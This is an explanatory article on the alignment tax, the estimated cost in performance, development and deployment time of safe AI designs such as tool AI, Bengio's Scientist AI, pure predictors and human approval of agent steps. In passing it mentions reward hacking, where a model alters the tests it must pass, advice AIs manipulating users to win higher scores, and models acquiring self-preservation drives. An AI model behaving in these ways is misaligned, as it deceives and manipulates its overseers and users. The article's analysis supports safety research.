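# What proposed safe AI designs are estimated to cost in competitiveness

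## What makes a safe AI design uncompetitive, and how is the cost measured?

A safe AI design is a plan for building an AI system that is less likely to cause serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing aims its makers didn't intend. Alignment is the part of this work that tries to get a system to do what people want. Most safe designs have drawbacks. The system may give worse answers, need more staff and computing to build, or reach customers later than one built without the precautions. Researchers call these drawbacks the alignment tax. A design is uncompetitive when the tax is so large that developers who use the design fall behind those who don't. The usual fear is that no one will build such a design, however safe it is.

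The designs depart in different ways from the usual method of making a language model. That method starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. A training program improves the predictions by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. They first use good answers written by people, then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

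The source of the score matters a great deal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its predictions serve as the score. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final result, and feedback based only on that result is called outcome-based supervision. Developers have used it to make reasoning models, which write a chain of thought (text for their own use) while working towards an answer, and agents, which choose and take a series of actions towards a goal. The best-known weakness of outcome-based supervision is reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score in a way the designers did not want, for instance by altering the tests its program has to pass.

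Seven designs recur in the debate over cost:

- A tool AI answers, predicts or advises, and leaves the acting to people.
- Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would explain and predict without goals of its own, and could also serve as a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an answer or action judged too likely to cause harm.
- Process-based supervision gives the model feedback on each step of its work.
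- A myopic objective gives an action no credit for what happens after the current step, so that training never rewards a scheme with a later payoff.
- Guaranteed safe AI combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks proofs that the system will stay within the specification.
- Interpretability checks hold back a finished model until researchers have examined its weights and activations, the intermediate values it computes, for signs of danger.
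- Readable models have workings that people can follow from the start, which would spare researchers the job of deciphering them afterwards.

### The alignment tax and its parts

The term is recent. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces its first recorded use to a talk in San Francisco in August 2019 by Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky had put it in terms of time: the reading list in EA Forum's *Alignment tax* includes a page by Yudkowsky from February 2017 with the title *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.)

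The glossary of LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, defines the tax as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative, including developer time, computing and lost performance as well as money. The less safe alternative is called the baseline. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the baseline, to the point where aligning the system destroys all of its usefulness and the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. Christiano saw two ways to deal with a tax between these extremes: companies and governments can become willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it.

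Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from around the end of 2022. The performance tax is any drop in the system's performance compared with the baseline. The development tax is the researcher time, human feedback and computing that go into aligning the system. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release.

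Leike roughly estimated two of these for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and the forerunner of ChatGPT. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT's development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, since a team needs the same software and much the same human labelling for a model ten times larger. The delay was about nine months the first time OpenAI went through the whole sequence (collecting prompts, demonstrations and comparisons, training the reward model, reinforcement learning, human evaluation), but by the time of the essay a team could reuse enough code and data to finish in three.

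These early estimates come from one company and predate the spread of reasoning models and agents, so they are more useful for identifying what to measure than for judging how large each item is in 2026. Leike also gave a reason to expect the delay to grow again: once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, existing methods are no longer good enough and developers have to build new ones.

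Research can lower the development tax, as can practice. Human comparisons are expensive, and Amanda Askell and colleagues, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), looked for a way to use fewer. They first trained the model that predicts human preferences on public judgements people had already made, such as Stack Exchange and Reddit ratings and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. The model then learned considerably more from each comparison the researchers had to pay for.

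How much tax a developer can accept depends on what the system is for. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where companies sell similar models and customers can switch easily. But he considered a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax potentially acceptable for a laboratory that uses AI in-house to do alignment research. For example, if an untaxed AI could do the alignment work for a new model at 1% of that model's development cost, a 1,000% tax would make the work eleven times as expensive, or 11% of the development cost.

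### Turning lost performance into computing

A drop of a few points on a test is hard to compare with a budget. Leike suggested measuring how much more inference compute the safer model needs to match the baseline's score. Suppose the baseline scores Z on a task and the safer model scores Z′, which is lower. If the safer model needs T% more inference compute to reach Z, the performance tax is T%.

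The simplest way to use the extra computing is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to the same question and a person or a program picks the best. If the safer model always needs two answers to match one from the baseline, it uses twice the computing, and the tax is 100%.

If a system needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it writes 90 + 40 = 130 answers over 100 tasks where the baseline writes 100, so the tax is 30%. Leike's essay gives 40%, from multiplying four by 10%, but that includes the first answer on each hard task, which the baseline also has to write. Counted the same way, best-of-2 would have a tax of 200%. In general, needing n answers on a fraction f of tasks and one on the rest gives a tax of f × (n − 1).

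The conversion produces a number that a finance department can use. It works only if someone can tell which answer is best, which is easy for a program that comes with tests and hard for legal advice. Repeated sampling must also eventually produce the better answer. If a design removes an ability, as a tool AI does by not acting, resampling can't restore it, and the cost has to be expressed another way. The company also pays for the computing on every use, so that cost grows with the number of customers, whereas it pays most of the development tax once per model or less often.

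### When a tax is too high

Whereas the tax is a quantity, competitiveness is a judgement about whether a developer could bear that tax and still keep up with rivals. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, separated two such judgements in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Training competitiveness is whether a developer with a reasonable lead could train the design without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work that people want advanced AI for. A design can have one without the other. For example, a system may be cheap to train but unable to do half the jobs people want done, or able to do all of them but too expensive for any company to train. Hubinger also argued that safety researchers should care about competitiveness because doing nothing, though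 perfectly safe, doesn't help if others go on building.

Neither definition covers timing in much detail. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) treats date as a separate category alongside performance and cost. In one of its scenarios, an AI system reaches a level at which it improves very rapidly, and its owner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses in that scenario. In another, AI agents take over the economy gradually across several decades, so capability for the money matters and a delay of 100 days hardly does. The seriousness of a time-to-deployment tax therefore depends on a forecast of how suddenly AI will advance, and people who disagree about the forecast will rank the same designs differently.

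The safety tax also changes as AI improves. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) treats it as a curve showing how much must be spent on safety at each level of capability, as a share of spending on capability, to keep the risk tolerable. Engineers can solve some safety problems once and then apply the solution at almost no cost, as with fire-resistant building materials. Other problems, such as computer security, keep returning because each advance in the technology opens new points of attack. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak of the curve matters most. If the required tax never passes 0.1%, the world should manage fairly easily. If it ever reaches a thousand times the spending on capability, paying it would take very serious coordination, even if the tax later fell a long way. The curve also depends on how much risk people will accept, so a low estimate may reflect a high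 tolerance for danger.

### The choice of baseline

Every estimate of the tax is a difference between two systems, and changing the baseline can turn a loss into a gain. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Safety Tax* by measuring the same model at several stages. They started with an openly available model that answers without long reasoning, took a version that other researchers had given reasoning training, and then trained that version on 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful requests. They tried two sets of examples: SafeChain, which contains long chains of thought that end in a refusal, and DirectRefusal, which contains a short fixed thought and an immediate refusal. The reasoning score below is the average over two mathematics tests and one test of PhD-level science questions. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

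| Version of the model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8% |

SafeChain lowered the reasoning model's score by 7.09 points, and that drop is the alignment tax. The finished product still scores 15.55 points higher than the original model, and a company could truthfully advertise that gain. But the original model is the wrong baseline for the tax. It gave fewer harmful answers than the finished product, so it is not the less safe system, and a developer that already had the reasoning model would not otherwise have released the older one.

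*SAVeR²* (2026) expresses this choice as a formula, in which the tax is the model's reasoning score before safety training minus its score afterwards, or zero if the score did not fall. A model that improves therefore has a tax of zero, whereas Leike allowed for a negative alignment tax when the safer system is also more useful or cheaper.

The table also shows that a drop in score means little without the gain in safety that came with it. DirectRefusal lowered the score by more than four times as many points as SafeChain did, but it almost eliminated harmful answers. On another reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, SafeChain lowered the science test score by only about one point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost eight points on that test and became no safer.

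Some losses in capability are intended. When the Chinese company Moonshot prepared its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of tasks on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version trained with that material included. The same 9.5-point loss that makes the model less useful to criminals is a performance tax for a security firm that tests its clients' defences.

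### Four ways of arriving at an estimate

If nobody has built a design, its cost can only be estimated by reasoning about how it would work, as Hubinger's paper does throughout. For example, reinforcement learning in a complicated environment looks expensive compared with plain language modelling, because the model has to gather its data by acting and learns little from each attempt. But Hubinger pointed out that this difference doesn't matter if language modelling alone can't produce a powerful system. This kind of reasoning can show what the cost depends on, and sometimes that a design could never do a certain job. It can't give the cost as a percentage, and anyone who rejects a premise can reject the conclusion.

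A matched experiment can estimate the cost of a safety measure by comparing two versions of a system that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that measure. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) did this for four open models in six languages, using requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. Another model judged which version's answer was more helpful, and the cost was the share of cases in which it preferred the version without safety training. That cost was generally higher in other languages than in English. Testing only a safety-trained model could not have established this, since a poor answer in Thai might only mean that the model was already bad at Thai. On two of the three sets of requests, the safety-trained models refused hardly more often than their counterparts. They lost mainly because their answers were less usable and less complete, which a count of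 refusals would have missed. The paper also found that the cost for one model, Qwen3, looked low in some languages because its safety training was not taking effect there.

Results from matched experiments may not apply to other models or set-ups. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the measured trade-offs to particular training and evaluation set-ups and warns against assuming that a loss is unavoidable. Wiktionary quotes a remark by Askell and colleagues that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes". If so, a loss measured on a small model would overstate the loss for a large one. Matched experiments are even more limited for designs such as guaranteed safe AI, because an experiment needs a working system that does the same job as the baseline.

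One component of a safe design can often be measured even when the total cost can't. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports the computing used to train InstructGPT in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a day. Training on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, which together is 1.8% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Leike's guess for the cost of all of InstructGPT's development was 5–20% of GPT-3's. That percentage is about three to eleven times as high because it includes the labellers, the software and the researchers' time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one measures computing and the other total cost. Still, the gap gives an idea of how far a firm figure for one component can fall short of the total, so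 such a figure is best read as a minimum.

The last method is to look at which techniques developers adopt. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of adding synthetic text to pretraining data to improve a model's later behaviour, states that companies are more likely to adopt a technique that is simple to implement and does little damage to general capability. If that is right, wide adoption is evidence that a technique's tax is acceptable, including the parts outsiders can't measure, such as disruption to a company's existing software. Adoption doesn't show how large the tax is, only that the adopter thought the technique worth using despite it. Failure to adopt is even harder to interpret. A company may not use a design because the tax is too high, because it doubts that the design works, or because nobody there has looked into it. Customers' choices are also hard to interpret. Leike noted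 that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with tighter restrictions than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and that the rivals were more widely used, but the products differed in several other ways, and Leike claimed only a correlation.

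## What is lost if AI gives answers but does not act?

The usual example of a tool AI is a route planner. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell used Google Maps to explain the idea in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Google Maps considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

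In Karnofsky's account, an agent differs from a tool by one instruction. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given their data. A tool then explains the result to a person, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. Programmers could separate calculating from acting in almost all the software of the time, and Karnofsky expected the same of advanced AI. He saw no reason for a program that only displays its results to mislead anyone about them, and people could examine its predictions before anyone acted on them.

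Karnofsky also answered two objections relevant to competitiveness. The first was that a tool may need new data to score its options well, and collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could report what data it needed and why, and could take a short list of safe actions, such as web searches, by itself. The second was that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky did not rule this out, but thought the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which is a job more for security and law than for design.

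Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extended the idea from a single program to many. In this scheme, called comprehensive AI services, each system does a bounded job, and some systems develop new ones when people ask for them. No single job needs every ability, since driving a car has little in common with proving a theorem. Some of the services are agents, such as self-driving cars, so Drexler's version gives up less than Karnofsky's. It does without a single general agent that could do everything and pursue open-ended goals.

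Drexler thought that little or nothing would be lost if AI gave answers but did not act. In engineering design, for example, one component would discuss the client's wishes, another would turn them into a specification, and others would generate, simulate and score candidate designs. A general agent would have to do the same work internally. People would choose among the results, which Drexler considered a benefit because the aim is to find out what they want. Drexler acknowledged the criticism that so many separate systems could be expensive to develop, but replied that developers already build complex products by combining components.

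An AI that only gives advice can still do harm by persuading people to act. If a developer trains the AI to bring about good results, it can score higher by making its advice hard to refuse. Drexler's solution was to score the advice by how well things would go if the client followed it, which removes any reward for persuasion. But Drexler also warned that companies competing for users may prefer advice that appeals to users over advice that helps them. An honest tool could therefore lose customers to a manipulative one even if nobody built an agent.

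### Two claims with different costs

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, is the best-known reply to Karnofsky and makes two claims. The first is that agents save the time of the people who would otherwise approve and carry out each action. If so, a tool AI takes more staff time and causes delays even when its answers are as good as an agent's. The second is that a system becomes more capable by choosing what to look at, compute and try. If so, a tool AI gives worse answers, even to questions that call for no action.

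The labour claim starts from the premise that customers want results. A traveller, for example, wants directions only in order to arrive. Gwern then applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If people account for a share h of the total time, no improvement in the AI can make the process more than 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person who accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions limits any future speed-up to a factor of two. The owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI improves.

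People may also stop improving on the AI's choices. In "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Chess has a single agreed measure of success, but a person who approves an AI's actions for safety is looking for harms that the AI's own score may leave out, and can be useful long after the AI becomes better at the task. Gwern's other worry, that people who rarely need to overrule a machine lose the skill to do so and start approving everything, applies to safety approval as well as chess.

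The claim about learning depends on some data being far more informative than others. Suppose a substance becomes harmful above a certain dose, and the threshold could be any of 1,000 values. Finding the exact value can take on the order of a thousand tests if the doses are chosen at random. A system that chooses its own tests can start in the middle, halve the range each time and finish in ten. Gwern finds similar gains at every level of machine learning, including which parts of an input a network concentrates on, which examples it trains on and how engineers design it. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that had never appeared in human games.

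Gwern adds a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when acting helps will at least match any tool, because it can always choose to only answer. The proof doesn't show how large the advantage is or what is needed to obtain it. Many of the examples also involve no action outside the developer's own computers. A company can let a program choose its training data, or play millions of games against itself, and then sell it as an adviser that suggests moves. The claim that acting helps an AI learn is therefore strongest against designs that exclude trial and error from training as well as from use, and in fields where knowledge has to come from real-world experiments.

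### How approval time adds up

The labour cost is easiest to see in a task with many steps. In an invented example, an agent needs 200 steps to fix a fault in a company's software and spends 30 seconds on each. A person needs two minutes to read and approve each step. If that person also has other work, each request waits 15 minutes before they get to it.

| Arrangement | Agent's time | Reviewing | Waiting | Total |
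|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 1 h 40 min | none | none | 1 h 40 min |
| Approval of every step, reviewer always ready | 1 h 40 min | 6 h 40 min | none | 8 h 20 min |
| Approval of every step, reviewer busy | 1 h 40 min | 6 h 40 min | 50 h | 58 h 20 min |
| Approval of the five steps that are hard to undo, reviewer busy | 1 h 40 min | 10 min | 1 h 15 min | 3 h 5 min |

Even with a reviewer who does nothing else, the task takes five times as long. Reviewing time grows in proportion to the number of steps, from 40 minutes for 20 steps to 6 hours 40 minutes for 200 and almost 67 hours for 2,000. The relative delay also grows as the AI gets faster. If the agent needed 3 seconds a step, it would finish 200 steps alone in 10 minutes, but with approval it would still take 6 hours 50 minutes, or 41 times as long. A strict tool AI would be slower still, because the person would have to carry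 out each step as well as approve it.

The last row shows why few people would choose to approve every step. Letting the agent take the harmless steps by itself removes most of the delay, but then it is no longer a tool AI, and safety depends on someone having correctly identified the harmful steps in advance.

Approving steps in batches helps only when the steps don't depend on each other. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. A tool AI can handle the thousand problems with little loss, since a person can submit them all at once and read the answers in any order. In debugging,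 the next question depends on what happened after the last answer, so the person has to stay involved throughout.

### What agents can do alone

Agents can now complete tasks long enough for the labour cost to matter. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If longer tasks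 need proportionally more steps, the number of approvals needed for the longest tasks doubles just as often.

The horizons are imprecise. Cotra's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks that were long enough. Equal multiples of a horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

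A model with a week-long horizon could still do much of the thinking and write most of the code if it were used as a tool AI, while a person ran the programs and reported the results back. Users would lose the time that person spent, plus whatever went wrong in the relaying, rather than a week of work on each task. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which makes them closer to a job for a new freelancer than to the daily work of an experienced employee.

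Agents save less when somebody has to check and redo their work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. But models are improving at this kind of work. METR rated recent ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. For work like this, a company that used a tool AI would give up less than the time horizons suggest.

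The largest reported gain at a workplace comes from a heavily redacted METR study of Anthropic. Newsroom America reports that the study found AI might be doubling the speed of the company's AI progress. Some of that gain would remain if staff had only a model that answered questions, but the figure covers all of the company's AI use and does not show how much.

### What models learn by trying

The claim about learning needs a different kind of evidence. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Seed research team at the Chinese company ByteDance, tested how much agents improve while they work on a problem. Its 134 tasks include scientific modelling, software engineering, formal mathematics and games, and experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on each. The agents could run an unlimited number of their own tests. They could also submit work to a separate judge, which scored it against hidden criteria and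 returned feedback. Five models made three 12-hour attempts at every task, and some runs lasted up to 72 hours.

Averaged over all the tasks, the scores followed a regular curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the best score so far after time t, S_max is the score the model would eventually approach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steeply the score rises. If β were 1, a model would reach 75% of S_max at three times t_mid and 90% at nine times. The curve fitted the averages almost perfectly, and a fit to the first 6.5 hours closely predicted the remaining 5.5.

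A best-so-far score can never fall, so some of the rise would come from having more attempts, even if the agent learned nothing. But the researchers also found that one continuous run did better than several independent restarts, which suggests that the agents used what they had learned. This supports Gwern's argument for learning within a task. It doesn't show how much worse a tool would do, which would require comparing the agents with a model that had to answer without trying anything. It also doesn't concern training, because the agents gained their experience during the task, after developers had trained the models.

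The most relevant evidence on training is recent progress in mathematics and programming, which Newsroom America attributes to reinforcement learning. But a developer can train a model this way and then release it only to answer questions. The product would keep most of the benefit of trial and error in training and lose the kind of improvement that *EdgeBench* measured. It could recover some of that improvement if the developer let it run code in a sealed workspace, which Karnofsky's short list of safe actions might allow. How much learning a tool AI loses thus depends on whether its developer counts an experiment in a sealed workspace as an action.

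### Could a pure predictor keep up?

A stricter design would also avoid trial and error in training, and use a model only to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues in detail that this could be competitive. A pretrained model has learned something about the world that produced its training text. A user can steer its predictions by supplying an observation, a technique called conditioning. For example, someone who wants a research problem solved could give the model the opening of a report by an expert on that problem, and the model would predict the rest.

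The training would add little cost because developers already do most of it. At the time, pretraining used the vast majority of the computing that went into a large language model, and the authors guessed that later training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. The extra effort would go into choosing observations carefully. The model should predict only people, because if it predicted what another AI would write, it could reproduce the output of a dangerous one.

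That restriction limits the model to what the authors call the "max human" level, meaning whatever a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. A task that takes an expert a week is far below this limit. Below it, they argue, agents have no great advantage in planning, since a model that predicts people can also predict their plans. The design would fall behind on problems that no such group could solve, but the authors hoped that developers would by then have used it to work out how to align stronger systems.

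They also identified weaknesses below the limit. A predictor spends some of its capacity on details that don't matter, such as which synonym a writer will choose, though the authors expected this loss to be small. They were more worried that a model imitating human reasoning in its chain of thought would divide a hard problem into parts that suit people, when a different division might suit the model's strengths better. They called this "overall a serious problem".

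The premise that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities from pretraining has held up worst. If reinforcement learning now adds abilities, a pure predictor lacks them, and its disadvantage grows as the method improves. The paper allowed for this possibility, saying its approach would require developers to stop or substantially change any later training that made a model something other than a predictor. Its argument also answers only the claim about learning. A predictor that writes an excellent plan still needs someone to carry it out, and so does Bengio's Scientist AI when people use it to answer questions.

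### Where one good answer is enough

Some work doesn't require the AI to carry out the plan. Gwern's essay describes a model that predicts which chemical compounds will make useful drugs, while doctors run the trials. Amdahl's law favours the tool here, because the trial is the slow step. To use invented figures again, if a committee takes a day to approve a compound for a three-year trial, its decision adds less than 0.1% to the total time. A slightly better prediction of which compound will work is worth more than the time saved by letting the AI act.

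Drexler distinguished tactical decisions from strategic ones. In missile defence and high-speed trading, an organisation that waits for human approval loses, and Drexler expected AI to take control of such decisions. Strategic decisions are less urgent, and mistakes in them do more harm. An AI that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could choose among them quickly. People can also approve a rule in advance. The United States, for example, revises its nuclear strategy over years, but the strategy provides for an immediate response. On this view, the extra human labour is concentrated in fast work with many steps, including much of the software engineering that agents already do.

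None of these studies measures everything that is lost by giving up agents. METR's horizons show what agents can finish alone, and *EdgeBench* shows how much they improve with time, but neither compares an agent with the same model restricted to giving answers. A recent trial suggests how to make that comparison. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. A similar trial could measure the loss in labour by giving both groups the same model and letting it act for only one of them. Measuring the loss in learning would require a more expensive experiment, with two models trained on equal budgets, only one of which learned from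 its own attempts.

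## What would Bengio's Scientist AI cost?

Scientist AI is a proposed design for a safe AI system built around a predictor. Its designers expect the system to cost about as much as an ordinary model and to perform at least as well. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and others, 2025) described the idea earlier that year, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives it a mathematical form.

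A pretrained language model predicts what a person would write next. Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability that a statement about the world is true. Nobody has built it at full scale, so estimates of its loss in competitiveness come from reasoning about the design.

### How the design works

LawZero would first convert the training data into two kinds of records. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven theorem. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s², and the record would state only that the society made this claim in 2025. A thousand more such claims would do little to make a flat Earth more probable, because a group's shared false belief explains them better.

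LawZero would then train a neural network, the predictor, to estimate Q(y|x), the probability that statement y is true given statement x. The target for these estimates is the Bayesian posterior:

P_n(y|x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is the set of n records, and P_0 is the prior. The prior gives every possible account of how the world works a starting probability, and favours accounts with short descriptions. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the accounts that explain the records well. No computer could do this calculation in full, so training only moves the network's estimates towards the exact result.

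A second component, the Explainer, uses ordinary sentences to propose hidden causes for the records. Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible causes. This trains the predictor to judge truth in subjects such as politics and psychology, where nearly all the data are things people said.

Training scores the predictor only on how well it accounts for the fixed set of past records, never on what happens after someone receives its answer. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. It is meant to remove any incentive to flatter users or steer events, though the predictor can still forecast the effects of actions, including its own answers.

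The last part is a guardrail, which uses the same network. Ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, obtains two more estimates of how likely a specified harm is, one if the system releases its answer and one if it withholds it. If releasing the answer raises the risk too much, the user gets no prediction.

### One query from start to finish

Suppose a doctor asks whether a new migraine drug works, and the only relevant record is the manufacturer's claim that it does. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Records about other drugs suggest that 30% of such drugs work, and that manufacturers claim success for 95% of the drugs that work and 80% of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this one works is

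(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 0.34

The claim raises the probability by only four percentage points, because manufacturers nearly always make it. A language model continuing the manufacturer's leaflet would write that the drug works.

The network's quick estimate may differ from this ideal answer, so the system can also reason through an explanation. The Explainer might propose the statement "the company tested the drug against a placebo before making the claim". If the predictor estimates a 20% chance that the statement is true, and a 70% chance that the drug works if it is true and 25% if it is false, the answer is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.34. Other explanations would give somewhat different answers, and the system averages them. It can also show the doctor which statements it used.

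The guardrail then checks the risk of a particular harm, such as serious injury to the patient. Suppose the predictor estimates this risk at 0.1% if the system withholds the answer and 0.2% if it releases it. The rule uses the increase in the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. Here the increase is about 0.69, so the doctor receives the answer of 34% if the threshold is 1 but nothing if it is 0.5.

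A rule of this form is strict about rare harms. The threshold of 0.5 would block an answer that injured one more patient in a thousand, but release one that raised a risk from 10% to 11%, which is ten more in a thousand. Designers could set a different threshold for each kind of harm, and Bengio thinks society should decide how much risk to accept.

### What each part adds to the bill

Preparing the data is a development tax, and a developer could reuse the prepared data for many models. It needs little human labour, since engineers would classify whole databases rather than individual statements. But software has to break an enormous amount of text into statements and attribute each one. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for this software but don't give a finished algorithm. As a rule of thumb, running a network over a text takes about a third of the computing needed to train it on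 that text. If a model a tenth the size of the final one read and rewrote all the data, it would add about 7% to the computing for training. The added labels also make the text longer, so training on it takes more computing.

The choice between training from scratch and fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model, matters much more. Fine-tuning is far cheaper, but it forfeits the mathematical guarantee. The guarantee is an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

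P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Suppose randomly initialised networks are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper expects R to be tiny, because causing serious harm would take many misjudgements that all favour the same harmful plan, and a random network is very unlikely to make them. It expects C to be small because training does not reward consequences. If training starts from an existing language model instead, the share of dangerous networks could be much larger from the start, because the model has already learned to imitate people and Bengio believes that it picks up human drives such as self-preservation in the process.

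The paper illustrates the scale with a chatbot that gradually harms the mental health of 100 users, which would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The paper gives this figure only as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence. The assumption matters a good deal because errors within one network often have a common cause. If a single misunderstanding about how people become vulnerable produced all 10,000 errors, their joint probability would be close to that of the misunderstanding. Experiments could show that R is too large, but the paper acknowledges that experiments alone can't prove it is small. A developer that paid for training from scratch would get a guarantee that depends on two quantities nobody can yet calculate.

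Consequence invariance also restricts how a company can improve its product. The company could not release two versions and keep the one whose answers led to better results, because that would select a predictor by its consequences. It could add the outcomes to the data for a later training run, but would have to wait for that run.

Averaging over explanations adds computation to every answer. If the Explainer proposes ten sets of four statements, the predictor has to judge 40 statements and estimate the answer ten times, which makes 50 estimates where the quick route needs one. The guardrail's two harm estimates could each need another 50, for a total of 150. The baseline is a reasoning model that may write thousands of words before it answers and runs its whole network at least once for each word. An estimate is a single number, so 150 of them could take less compute than a long chain of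 thought, depending on how much text the Explainer writes. No published measurement shows which takes less.

The competitive loss from withheld answers is the hardest to estimate, because extra computing may not recover those answers. The system would also give many answers that are predictions but not very useful. In an April 2026 interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin asked whether Scientist AI might answer "I don't know" all the time outside mathematics and science. Bengio replied that in a subject with too little information it would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, and that people should want this when safety is at stake. His reply works well for a guardrail, but frequent uncertainty, even when justified, puts a product at a disadvantage against confident assistants.

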